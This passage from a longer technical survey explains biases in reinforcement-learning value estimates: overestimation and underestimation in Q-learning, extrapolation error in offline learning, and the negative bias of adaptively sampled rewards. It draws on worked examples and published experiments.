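In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) studied how fast errors shrink in tabular Q-learning with a constant learning rate. A positive error on any action can raise the maximum in its state, but a negative error can lower the maximum only if no other action has a high enough estimate to replace it. Lee derived separate upper bounds for the two kinds of error, and the bound for positive errors can shrink more slowly.

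One of Lee's examples has a single state, a discount of 0.9, and two actions that never earn a reward, so both true values are 0. The first action makes up 90% of the training data and the second 10%, and their initial estimates are −20 and 1. The second estimate is always higher, so every target is 0.9 times that estimate. Moving the second estimate all the way to its target would remove only a tenth of its error, and a learning rate of 0.05 reduces that to 0.5% per update. Only 10% of updates are to the second action, so if each step applies the average update, its error takes nearly 1,400 steps to halve.

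The estimate for the first, common action climbs from −20 to 0 in about 70 steps and then keeps rising until it is about 91% of the estimate for the second, rare action. By then, the overestimate of the second action has spread to the first. An agent that chose its own actions would correct this sooner because it would usually take the second action, but the sampling rates in the example are fixed.

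Lee compares upper bounds, so these results do not prove that Q-learning's errors are positive on average. Lee also says that negative errors need not shrink faster than positive ones in every problem. The analysis assumes that every state-action pair keeps appearing in the data, so it does not cover actions that the agent never tries.

### Corrections that overshoot

Many actor-critic methods, including TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic, use a blunter correction called clipped double Q-learning. They train two critics and take the lower of their two values for the next action a′, which the actor chooses:

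target = r + γ · min( Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′) )

Both critics train towards this target on the same data, so their errors are less independent than Double Q-learning is meant to make them. If the errors were independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the lower of the two would average −1/3, by the same calculation that gives +1/3 for the higher. Bootstrapping with γ = 0.9 would compound this into an underestimate of 3. An actor that favours actions the critics overrate would offset some of that underestimate.

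The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends the low estimates because underestimation usually just slows learning, whereas overestimation can drive the actor towards actions that only appear valuable. But *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) found that underestimation can also hurt performance. Replacing the minimum of the two critics with their mean or maximum raised the value estimates and often improved the performance of agents with small actor networks, and in some tasks it also helped actors of the usual size. *On The Estimation Bias In Double Q-learning* (Ren, Zhu and Hu, 2021) showed that underestimation in Double Q-learning may create several stable but non-optimal solutions, so an agent might settle on a poor one.

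Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning on a problem with one state and between 20 and 80 actions, all with an average reward of 0. After 10,000 updates, the highest estimate was above the true value under Q-learning and below it under Double Q-learning, and both errors grew with the number of actions. Van Hasselt's proof that there is no bias when all actions are equally good covers only a single choice with independent estimates. In this test the estimates were not independent, because each of Double Q-learning's two tables had trained on targets from the other.

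Li and colleagues proposed an adjustable compromise between Q-learning and Double Q-learning. Their method selects the K actions with the highest values in one table, and the target uses the highest value among those actions in the other table. With K = 1 this is Double Q-learning, and with every action selected it has the upward bias of Q-learning. The direction of the error therefore depends on the designer's choice of K. These corrections apply whether or not the agent has tried the action, unlike methods that deliberately lower the values of untaken actions.

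### What the bias implies for an untaken action

Maximisation bias affects the highest estimate in a state, and it gives no reason to think that a particular lower estimate is too high. In Thrun and Schwartz's setting with three equally good actions, the errors average zero and the highest error averages 0.5e, so the other two must average −0.25e. An estimate should therefore be expected to be slightly too low if all we know is that it is not the highest. The engineer who found a 7 for Right, below Left's 10, could not justify lowering the 7 by maximisation bias.

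Overestimates in later states can also raise an action's estimate through its training targets, but an untaken action receives no targets. Suppose the roulette player had never placed one of the 170 bets. In a table, that bet's estimate would have stayed at the initial $0, which is nearly correct, while the others rose above $22. The untaken bet would have looked much worse than equally bad bets because Q-learning had overestimated the ones the player placed. In a network, some of the excess would probably spread to the untaken bet through shared weights.

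Nagarajan, White and Machado compared estimates with returns in Atari episodes where the agent made a random move only once in 1,000 steps. Nearly all the estimates they checked were therefore for greedy actions, so their measurements don't show how often the agent overvalues actions it doesn't take.

An action the agent has not taken can also have the highest estimated value. In offline learning, the agent cannot try that action to correct the estimate, so errors on actions missing from the data become the larger problem.

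## Extrapolation error when learning from a fixed dataset

Suppose the robot at the junction learns offline and its network outputs 14 for Right, whose true value is 2. Right then has the highest estimate at the junction, so Q-learning uses the 14 in the target for every recorded step that leads there. The robot cannot try the corridor and find out that the estimate is wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues call this kind of error extrapolation error. It enters an estimate when the learned policy picks an action that the dataset rarely or never contains in the next state.

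### Three sources of the error

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the error to missing data, biased estimates of what follows an action, and a mismatch between the actions in the data and those the learned policy would choose. The robot's log of 1,000 trips has all three problems. None of the trips went Right, and the only two that went down Middle were both unlucky, so they don't show what usually happens there. The other 998 went Left, so a network that cannot fit every trip will fit Left more accurately than Middle, even if the learned policy would always choose Middle.

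If the same robots recorded another million trips without turning right, the estimates for Left and Middle would improve, but the estimate for Right would have no better basis than before.

For a table of values, Fujimoto and colleagues give the error exactly. Let e(s,a) be the true value of an action under the learned policy π minus its learned value. Then

e(s,a) = Σ ( p(s′) − p̂(s′) ) × ( r + γ · Q̂(s′,π(s′)) ) + γ · Σ p(s′) · e(s′,π(s′))

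The sums run over the possible next states s′. Here p(s′) is the true probability of reaching s′, p̂(s′) is its frequency in the data, and Q̂ is the learned value. The first sum is the error that arises at this step because p̂ differs from p. The second is the error that bootstrapping carries back from the next state.

At the step before the junction, moving forward earns no reward and γ is 0.9. Moving forward always leads to the junction, both in the data and in reality, so the first sum is zero. The learned policy then turns right, where the error is 2 − 14 = −12, so the second sum is 0.9 × (−12) = −10.8. The estimate for moving forward is therefore 0.9 × 14 = 12.6. The best possible policy would get 9.9 from there, but the robot would get 1.8 because it will turn right. If a different route from that point were worth 11, the robot would still move forward and get 1.8.

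Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that the error is zero for every possible reward function only if the frequencies in the data match the true probabilities wherever the learned policy leads. If actions have no random effects, a policy can be evaluated without error as long as each step it involves was recorded at least once.

### A loop between taken and untaken actions

If the estimates were stored in a table, the estimate for Right would stay at 14, and its effect would shrink by 10% with each further step back from the junction. In a network, training that raises the estimate for moving forward can also raise the estimate for Right, which then raises the next target.

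A single state is enough to show what can happen. An agent has two actions, and both return it to the same state. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing. The data contain only the first action. With a discount factor of 0.9, its correct value is 10. Suppose the network shares one weight between the actions in such a way that its estimate for the untaken action is always k times its estimate for the taken one. If k is above 1, the untaken action has the higher estimate, and the target for the taken action is 1 + 0.9 × k × Q, where Q is the current estimate for the taken action. Training settles where Q equals its own target, which gives

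Q = 1/(1 − 0.9k)

| k | Final estimate for the taken action |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 10 |
| 1.05 | 18.2 |
| 1.1 | 100 |
| 1.2 | none, because it grows without limit |

With k = 1.2, each round of updates multiplies the estimate by 1.08 and adds 1. Even if the estimate started at the correct value of 10, it would pass 1,000 within 50 rounds. The estimate grows without limit once k reaches 1/γ, which is 1.11 here. With a discount factor of 0.99, which is common in deep reinforcement learning, this threshold is about 1.01, so overrating the untaken action by slightly more than 1% would be enough.

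The milder cases can't be detected from the training loss. With k = 1.05, the final estimate for the action the agent took at every step in the data is 18.2, which is 82% too high. The loss is still zero because the estimate equals its target.

Underestimates do not spread this way. With k = 0.95, the untaken action has the lower estimate, so the maximum excludes it and the taken action gets its correct value of 10. If k were equally likely to be 0.95 or 1.05, the estimate for the taken action would average about 14. This is why Fujimoto and colleagues say that extrapolation errors, which need not be positive, can produce lasting overestimation when an algorithm takes a maximum over them.

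Real networks do not keep a fixed ratio between estimates, but *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) describes the same cycle in actor-critic methods. Estimates vary most for actions missing from the data, so the actor is likely to favour one of them. That action's inflated estimate becomes part of the target for an action in the data. The estimate for the recorded action rises, and the estimates for the missing actions can rise with it because no data correct them. After many updates, the values can explode.

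### The Hopper experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested for extrapolation error with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), an actor-critic method for continuous actions. In each experiment, one agent controlled the robot and produced the data. A second agent, with its own random initial weights, learned only from those data. It controlled the robot only when being tested.

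| Experiment | Data for the second agent | Result for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | all 1 million steps of the first agent's training, with five times the usual noise setting on its actions | worse play and very unstable estimates |
| Concurrent | the same growing memory that the first agent was learning from, with the usual noise | worse play in every trial and diverging estimates |
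| Imitation | 1 million steps by an expert agent that had finished training | failure to learn and rapidly diverging estimates |

To check the estimates, the researchers took 100 state-action pairs from the data, ran an episode from each one to its end under the second agent's current policy, and calculated the discounted return.

The concurrent result is the most surprising, because the first agent used the same algorithm and learned well from the same data while controlling the robot. Its value estimates also stayed stable. It tended to try the actions it overrated, but it had no particular reason to try the ones the second agent overrated.

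In the imitation experiment, the second agent had the best examples, but nothing in its data showed that other actions were bad, so it soon switched to actions the expert never took. By contrast, DDPG learned successfully from only 5,000 random steps in two much smaller tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. Random actions cover most of what can happen in those tasks, but they would rarely keep a hopping robot upright for long.

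### Paired agents on Atari games

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) extended the concurrent experiment to 57 Atari games. They paired two Double DQN agents with separate random initial weights. One, the active agent, chose every action in the training data, and both trained on identical batches of those data in the same order. The design follows a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only the one that controlled their movements developed adequate vision.

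The passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were sufficient for the active agent. The researchers found the same effect in simpler control tasks, in miniature Atari-like games, and with the larger R2D2 agent.

The two networks tended to give similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took. Their values for other actions were less correlated, although Ostrovski and colleagues call this an informal observation. After 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. Many of these differences may have been harmless, since action gaps in Atari are often tiny. But one would expect this pattern if the data determine the estimates for common actions, while the estimates for other actions depend partly on the initial weights.

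The passive network strongly overestimated some values in about 12 of the 57 games, and the overestimation grew as training continued. The passive agents did badly in many more games than that, so strong overestimation cannot fully explain their poor performance.

### Sharing the active agent's targets

If bootstrapping were the main cause, better targets should have repaired the passive agent's play. The passive agent normally used its own networks to select and value the next action in its targets. Ostrovski and colleagues replaced the values alone, the selections alone, and then both with the active agent's. With both replaced, the two agents trained on identical data towards identical targets, which were good enough for the active agent to learn from.

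When the passive agent used the active agent's values in its targets, its overestimation disappeared, and its estimates were at a similar level overall to the active network's. But the gap in performance between the two agents narrowed only slightly, and the passive agent still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest of the four games tested, such as Pong.

In another variant, the researchers trained the passive network to match all of the active network's outputs, so it had a target for every action in each training state, including actions that neither agent was taking. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games. It worked much better than sharing only the targets for taken actions, which suggests that the missing information was mostly about the other actions. But the gap remained in some games, so matching the outputs on the active agent's data was not always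 enough.

### Starting from a good policy

The paired agents began with different weights, so a small initial difference might have grown during training. To rule this out, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent normally, copied it, and froze the original. The frozen agent kept playing to produce data, and the copy continued to learn from those data. The copy's performance collapsed rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though it started with a good policy and learned from data produced by that same policy.

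The copy collapsed more slowly when the memory was frozen instead, even though it then trained only on the original's last million steps and received no new experience. Those steps came from many successive versions of the policy, which had favoured different actions, whereas the endless new experience had all come from one policy.

The researchers then removed the maximum from the training targets by training the copy with SARSA, whose target uses the next action in the data. The copy's play collapsed just as badly. Finally, they removed bootstrapping and trained the copy to predict the actual returns from the recorded games, a form of ordinary supervised learning known as Monte Carlo evaluation.

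The Monte Carlo copy predicted the recorded returns well, but its play also collapsed when it chose actions by its own estimates. A network that started this stage with fresh random weights also learned to predict the returns, yet never played better than chance. The estimates for actions that the original rarely took had substantial errors, and some of those actions received the highest estimates. In games with action gaps as small as Seaquest's, even a small error can have this effect.

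A few wrong choices can make the remaining estimates less reliable, because each may lead the agent into a state that the frozen policy never visited. In such a state, even the estimates for its usual actions have no training data to support them. Ostrovski and colleagues see this drift after training as central to the failure. An estimate for an untaken action can therefore be wrong because the action is unfamiliar, the state is unfamiliar, or both.

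### What the network and the data contribute

After finding that the failure occurred even without bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues examined the role of the network and its data. They had the passive network share some of the active network's layers and train only the rest. It played better the more layers it shared, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the last layer. Fixing the earlier layers gave the passive network less freedom to treat different situations as alike.

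They also varied the size of both networks on small control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. According to the main text, the gap between active and passive agents was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that wide networks have less need to generalise to rarely seen actions, and that deep networks may tend towards simpler solutions that generalise too much. However, a sentence in the appendix gives the opposite relationship for both width and depth, so this evidence is weaker than the result for shared layers.

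Giving the passive agent more updates for each active update made it worse, which is hard to explain if it only needed more time to fit the data. Switching the optimiser to Adam improved both agents but left the gap between them largely unchanged.

When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent came closer to its score, and when it took fewer, the passive agent fell further behind. The gap hardly changed when the researchers added randomness to the game itself, making it sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of the one it had just chosen. That kind of randomness adds few examples of actions the agent would otherwise avoid.

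The most effective fix was to let the passive agent act. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did. The passive agent could therefore learn from another agent's experience, but it also needed some experience of the actions it had come to overrate.

### Bootstrapping as a cause or an amplifier

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem and does not cause it. The cause, on their account, is that a flexible network generalises wrongly to actions that its data hardly cover. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put more weight on bootstrapping itself. They start from an inequality for the total error after each round of Q-learning:

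total error at (s,a) ≤ new error at (s,a) + γ × largest previous error in the next state

If the next state is random, the last term is an average over the possible next states. The new error is the amount by which the network misses its current target. Kumar and colleagues expect this error to be large for actions outside the data, because training never directly reduces it for those actions. Bootstrapping then spreads the error to the values of actions inside the data.

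They illustrate this with a small grid in which the agent must travel from the top left corner to the bottom left. The policy that produced the data goes to the bottom right instead, with a little random exploration. Ordinary Q-learning spread large errors from the rarely visited squares to the frequently visited ones. When they restricted the maximum to policies close to the data, the errors stayed mostly in the rarely visited squares.

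Their experiments with simulated robots also produced value estimates far from the actual returns. An actor-critic agent trained offline on expert data for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, had negative returns but large positive value estimates, and adding samples did not fix this. Another standard method, TD3, often did well on data from a random policy, under which every action is equally likely, but poorly on expert data. As in the Hopper experiments, the quality of the recorded behaviour mattered less than how well it covered alternative actions.

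These results fit the view, shared by Ostrovski and colleagues, that unrecorded actions cause the problem. The two groups disagree about how much of the damage depends on bootstrapping, partly because they measured different things. Bootstrapping makes the values of recorded actions wrong, but an agent can also fail when those values are right if it ranks an unrecorded action above the recorded ones.

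An example by Fujimoto and colleagues separates the two effects. An agent moves between two places, called Home and Away here. Choosing Go at Home leads to Away and earns a reward of 1, and choosing Back at Away leads to Home. Only Go at Home earns a reward. The data contain one example of each of these two steps, which together make up the best policy. The learning method estimates an action's value from recorded uses of the same action in similar states. With one example of each action, it gives Go the same value in both places, and does the same for Back.

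With a discount factor of 0.9, Go at Home is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26, and Back when Away is worth 4.74. The method learns both values correctly because its maximum covers only recorded actions. But it also extrapolates a value of 5.26 to Go when Away, and this error alone makes the agent choose Go everywhere and stop earning rewards. If the maximum included unrecorded actions, the method would also bootstrap from the extrapolated value. The target for Go would become 1 + 0.9 × Q(Go), and its estimate would rise from 5.26, which is correct at Home, to 10.

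Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, measured how much taking a maximum over actions adds to overestimation in Atari. They compared Double DQN with a method that bootstraps only from actions in the data and takes a maximum only when it plays after training. They trained both on progressively smaller parts of a dataset and compared the estimated values with the returns the agents then earned. Double DQN's overestimation became severe as the data shrank, while the second method overestimated far less at every size. The two methods had similar median scores on the full dataset, and the second played better only when data were scarce.

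So removing the amplifier reliably made the estimates more realistic, but it improved play only in some conditions. The type of task may also matter. In the robot experiments of Kumar and colleagues, the actor can search a continuous range of actions for one that the critic overrates, whereas an Atari agent has at most 18 actions to choose from.

### The effect of large and varied datasets

The strongest evidence that ordinary offline learning can succeed comes from *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* by Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019). They trained five DQN agents on each of 60 Atari games and saved every step of training, about 50 million per agent, so each dataset ranges from random to skilled play. They then trained new agents offline on these datasets without constraining the agents to stay close to the recorded actions.

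The table shows results after five times as many updates as the original agents received. A score of 100% matches the fully trained online DQN, and 0% matches random play. QR-DQN learns a distribution of returns instead of a single average. REM (Random Ensemble Mixture) trains many value estimates together and mixes them in random proportions.

| Offline agent | Median score | Games (of 60) in which it beat online DQN |
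|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN, Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

Offline agents can thus outperform the best policy in their data without any special protection against errors in the values of untaken actions. The comparison somewhat favours them, however. The online DQN used the older optimiser, and Ostrovski and colleagues found that Adam improves online agents too. The offline agents also began to deteriorate after a certain number of updates, and Agarwal and colleagues picked the agents' best results by testing them in the games. Without access to the environment, they could not have chosen when to stop training that way.

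On five games, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched online DQN in most cases when trained on a random 10% of the recorded data, but with 1% their scores fell drastically and training diverged. The quality of the recorded play mattered less than the amount. When Agarwal and colleagues used only the first 20 million frames, from before the original agents had become skilled, the offline agents still beat the best policy in those data on most games.

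They also revisited the final-buffer experiment. They saved the million steps of data that a DDPG agent collected while training on three simulated robots, then trained other agents on that data. Offline DDPG again did poorly, but TD3, which uses the lower of two critics' values in its targets, clearly outperformed both offline DDPG and the agent that had collected the data. Some of the failure that Fujimoto and colleagues reported was therefore specific to DDPG.

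The choice of algorithm does not explain everything, because TD3 was also the standard method in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, where it did badly with a million steps from a single, partly trained policy. Both datasets were the same size, but one came from a policy that kept changing and the other from a fixed policy. As an agent learns, it takes up actions and later drops them, and its data include the results. Data from a fixed policy include such evidence only through the policy's random exploration.

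Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Agarwal and colleagues mainly to dataset size, since their passive agents learned from only the latest million steps. Giving the passive agent a larger memory helped, but it mostly delayed the decline. They also tried QR-DQN as a passive learner beside an active Double DQN. It matched the active agent in Space Invaders and beat it in Breakout, but in Pong and Seaquest it did worse than a passive Double DQN. An algorithm that does well on a large, varied dataset may still fail on a narrower one.

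Gulcehre and colleagues varied the coverage of a dataset by collecting data in a three-dimensional game from an expert agent, then from the same agent with 25% of its actions replaced by random ones. Imitating the recorded actions worked best on the pure expert data and much worse on the noisy data. The offline reinforcement learning methods either improved with the noise or stayed about the same. The mistakes in the noisy data gave these methods evidence about actions the expert avoided.

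A large dataset can still have poor coverage. In other levels of the same game, where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, an ordinary agent trained offline on 300 million steps did poorly. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that even this many steps covered only a small share of possible situations.

### Recent theory and errors in online learning

Work from 2026 mostly refines this account. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) also attribute accumulating error to actions outside the data. They add a small simulation in which, as observations increase, a fitted line approaches the true one and its range of uncertainty narrows. They infer that estimates are least certain for unfamiliar actions, and they use disagreement between two critics to steer training away from those actions. The simulation has no rewards or bootstrapping,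 so it illustrates the lack of data but not the loop through which errors then accumulate.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Frictional Q-Learning*, argue that extrapolation error depends on the direction in which an action departs from the data as well as the distance. Suppose a robot arm's two joints always turn together in the recorded movements. Turning both slightly further than before continues the pattern, while turning one forward and the other back breaks it. Kim and Lee expect the error to grow faster in the second case. They derive this from an analogy with friction and assumptions about the shape of the data, not from measurements of the error in each direction. If they are right, an action's distance from the nearest recorded action is not enough to judge how reliable its estimated value is.

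They also point out that a known theoretical bound on extrapolation error grows with 1/(1 − γ)². Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes that factor 100 times larger. The bound given by Kumar and colleagues contains the same factor. These bounds describe the worst case, so actual errors need not grow as fast. They are consistent with the single-state example, where a discount factor closer to 1 left less room for error.

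Extrapolation error can also disturb agents that learn online. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) gave a critic a much larger action-dependent input, hoping it would learn better features. Their agents, which controlled a simulated four-legged robot, improved overall but suffered sudden drops in reward that coincided with jumps in the estimated values. A smaller action-dependent input made the estimates steadier, as did limiting each target to the range of values the network gave to recorded actions. Online, such a limit only has to contain an overestimate until the agent tries the action and corrects it, but the agent may never try an action whose value it underestimates.

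## Underestimation of actions tried and abandoned

Two unlucky trips left the robot's estimate for Middle at 6, although the corridor is worth 11. If the two trips had been equally lucky instead, returning 15 and 17, the estimate would have been 16. That is above Left's 10, so the robot would have kept taking Middle. After 98 more trips averaging 11, the estimate would have fallen to 11.1.

The two errors start at the same size, 5 too low or 5 too high. After a lucky start, the robot keeps taking Middle, and later returns correct nearly all of the overestimate. After an unlucky start, it avoids Middle, so the underestimate remains. If both starts are equally likely, the final estimate averages 8.55, which is 2.45 below Middle's true average return of 11. Ostrovski and colleagues write that, in deep reinforcement learning, exploitation corrects overestimates and exploration corrects underestimates.

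### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one either. People and organisations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change, and Denrell and March showed that learning can produce this behaviour without either trait. A learner that repeats whatever has worked is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, and especially against risky and new ones.

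They also found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but leads to more tries of bad actions. A robot that made ten trips down a corridor before giving up on it would probably have kept Middle, but it would also have made ten trips down every bad corridor.

The bias against risk also appears in standard algorithms. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) proves that ε-greedy can become risk-averse although it compares only averages. The theorem covers choices between one action with a fixed reward and others with variable rewards, and it holds even if exploration fades so slowly that it never quite stops. In simulations without a fixed-reward action, the algorithm showed a weaker form of risk aversion.

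### Fewer trials instead of none

An agent that explores at random still takes an action after a bad start, but less often. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that this reduction is enough to cause a bias.

In Denrell's main example, rewards have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive and once more otherwise. If the first two rewards average +1, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17, because ten further rewards dilute the good start. If they average −1, the expected final average is −2/3. Over all possible starts, the final average has a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative average.

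With k first trials, h further trials after a good start, l after a bad one and a standard deviation of σ, the bias in this example is

−σ√k · (h − l) / ( √(2π) · (k + l)(k + h) )

Noisier rewards therefore make the bias larger. If the learner instead took more samples after a low first average, h would be smaller than l and the bias would be positive. Denrell proves that the bias has the same signs for any reward distribution if the number of further trials always rises (or always falls) with the first average. The result also holds for a learner that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reward, as Q-learning does when no further rewards follow.

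Random exploration can correct the low estimate for Middle, but slowly. With three actions and ε = 1%, the robot takes Middle about once in 300 visits to the junction. If every such trip returned 11, raising the average from 6 to above 10 would take nine more trips, or about 2,700 visits.

### The theorem on negative bias

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a general result for repeated choices in a single state, a setting known as a multi-armed bandit. The rule for choosing actions must meet two conditions:

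- **Exploit.** If the rule picks an action when its average reward so far is low, it would also pick the action if that average were higher and everything else were the same, including the number of trials.
- **Independence of irrelevant options.** When the rule does not pick an action, that action's past rewards have no influence on which of the others it picks.

Under these conditions, after any fixed number of rounds, the average reward observed from each action is, in expectation, at or below the action's true value. The two are equal only if the number of times the agent takes an action does not depend on that action's rewards. Greedy choice, ε-greedy and several more careful rules meet the conditions. With only two actions, the Exploit condition alone is enough.

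Nie and colleagues prove this for one action at a time, holding the other actions' rewards fixed, which the second condition makes possible. If the action has been lucky, Exploit makes further trials more likely, and they bring its average back towards the true value. If it has been unlucky, further trials are less likely and the low average tends to remain. The rigorous argument considers the rule that gives the highest expected average while satisfying Exploit. If that rule took the action more often after good rewards than after bad ones, taking it equally often after both would raise the expected average further, which contradicts the rule's being the best. The best case is therefore a rule that ignores the action's rewards, and its bias is zero.

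Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula. Let N be the number of times the agent takes an action, and M the average reward it observes. The total reward is M × N, and its expected value is the true value times the expected N. Rearranging gives

bias of M = −Cov(M, N) / E[N]

The covariance, Cov(M, N), is positive when high averages tend to go with many trials, and the bias is then negative.

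### Two actions and three rounds

The smallest example in Nie and colleagues has two actions, A and B, which each give a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose each gives 1 half the time. The agent tries each action once, then takes the one that gave the higher reward, choosing A if they tie. The four possible pairs of first rewards are equally likely, and the last two columns show the expected final averages.

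| First rewards (A, B) | Third action | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | A | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | A | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | A | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | B | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Mean** | | **0.4375** | **0.4375** |

Both actions have a true value of 0.5, so the agent underestimates each by 0.0625 on average. An abandoned action is undervalued on average, but not in every case. In the first row, the agent passes over B and keeps an estimate of 1 for it, which is too high.

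The example also shows how this bias can coexist with maximisation bias. The higher of the two final averages is 0.6875 in expectation, which is too high, and the lower is 0.1875, which is too low. A and B each have the higher average in some runs and the lower in others, and over all runs both average 0.4375.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading because the theorem covers only cases where the action and the number of rounds are fixed in advance. Stopping when an action's results look good tends to make its average too high. If an agent takes A and B in turn and stops at A's first success, A's average is 0.69 in expectation when its true value is 0.5. A follow-up, *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020), studies a procedure that stops once one action has been tried far more than the rest and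 declares it the best. It proves that an action's average is too high in the runs where that action is declared best and too low in the runs where another is.

### Greedy and confidence-bound rules

Nie and colleagues also compared greedy choice with lil' UCB, a rule that adds a bonus to each action's average. The bonus is large for actions with few trials, so two bad trips would not be enough to rule out Middle. They used three actions with average rewards of 2, 1.5 and 1, and ran each rule 1,000 times for 500 rounds. Both rules underestimated all three actions. The bias for the best action soon approached zero with lil' UCB but levelled off below zero with greedy choice, because in some runs the greedy agent settled on a worse action after the best one started poorly. Both rules could undervalue the worse actions for a long time, though lil' UCB did so less severely.

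In a second set of experiments, two actions had average rewards of 1 and 0.75. After 16 rounds, the bias was −0.32 with greedy choice, −0.29 with lil' UCB and −0.25 with ε-greedy at ε = 10%. Greedy choice still had a bias of −0.20 after 1,000 rounds, but Nie and colleagues report that the bias of ε-greedy essentially vanishes in long runs.

These averages are a poor guide to any single estimate. In greedy runs with five actions, an average of about 2.9 of the five estimates were too low after 100 rounds, only slightly more than half. The bias also depends on whether luck affects the agent's choices. Right is worth 2, so the robot would probably drop it after two trips whether they returned 0 or 5, and its estimate would be about as likely to be too high as too low. But Middle's value is close enough to Left's that the results of two trips would decide whether the robot drops it.

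One remedy is for the robot to make two trips each time it chooses a corridor, using one to guide later choices and the other only to estimate the corridor's value. As in Double Q-learning, the luck that affects the choice then does not affect the estimate. The expected average of the second set of trips through Middle would be 11 even if the first set had led the robot to abandon that corridor. But the estimate uses only half the data, and in Nie and colleagues' short greedy runs its mean squared error was 7% to 11% higher than that of the ordinary average.

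### Getting stuck permanently

A greedy agent can permanently abandon the best action after a single bad trial. If rewards are never negative, and the best action first yields a reward of 0 while another yields 1, the other action's average will always stay above 0, so the agent will never try the best action again. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, asked when knowing how the actions' rewards are related can prevent this.

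Their answer depends on whether knowing an inferior action's value is enough to reveal that it is inferior. If the robot knew in advance that one of the corridors was worth 11, it would know to look elsewhere once it learned that Left was worth 10. Without such knowledge, a world in which Left is worth 10 and is the best corridor fits everything the robot sees on its trips Left. Slivkins and colleagues call such a world a decoy. They prove that if a decoy exists and the agent starts with one trial of each action, there is some chance, possibly very small, that it will choose the decoy's best action forever.

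Decoys are common. When rewards are a linear function of an action's features, as in the robot's two-weight model, greedy choice can fail in this way in almost all problems. But a linear model can succeed without deliberate exploration if the agent faces sufficiently varied situations. The robot could then get the evidence it lacks about Middle from other junctions.

### When trying an action does not correct it

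The theorem concerns averages of observed rewards, but most Q-learning targets also contain estimates. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) shows that, with such targets, trying an overvalued action may fail to correct its value. In the paper's example, the agent starts each trial at the top of a small tree of states and receives a reward only at the bottom. It visits each bottom state less often than the top state, so the top state's targets can contain errors that the agent is slow to correct. A table of values would eventually recover, but in a network that treats different states alike, these errors can spoil estimates that were already correct.

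In one of their experiments, the error tended to grow for long periods of training in the states the agent's policy visited most. Missing data could not explain this, because the researchers had supplied every possible transition. When they trained on the true values instead, visiting a state tended to reduce its error until learning had converged. Overestimates in deep Q-learning can therefore last longer than the robot's example suggests, even for actions the agent takes often.

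If the robot uses a network, training on Left can also change its underestimate of Middle once the two bad trips drop out of memory. If the estimate rises above Left's, the robot tries Middle again and corrects the estimate, but if it falls to 3, the robot doesn't try Middle again and the error remains.

Schaul and colleagues found evidence that agents depend on retrying abandoned actions in this way. They made an Atari agent act on a copy of its network that was updated only every 120,000 frames, which removed most of the policy churn from its behaviour. When they also switched off random exploration, performance collapsed in most games. Churn would probably help less with retrying Middle, because its estimated value is 4 below Left's.

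### What non-choice implies about an estimate

The robot has never taken Right, so luck on past trips cannot have biased its estimate for Right. When a purely greedy robot goes Left, its estimate for Right can be no higher than its estimate for Left at that moment.

In a table, the entry for Right never changes, so the lowest such limit applies to all visits. If Left's estimate once fell to 8 after several bad trips and the robot still went Left, the entry for Right is at most 8. The entry has no lower limit, and the upper limit applies only to the estimate, so Right's true value could be 50 and the robot would still never have tried it.

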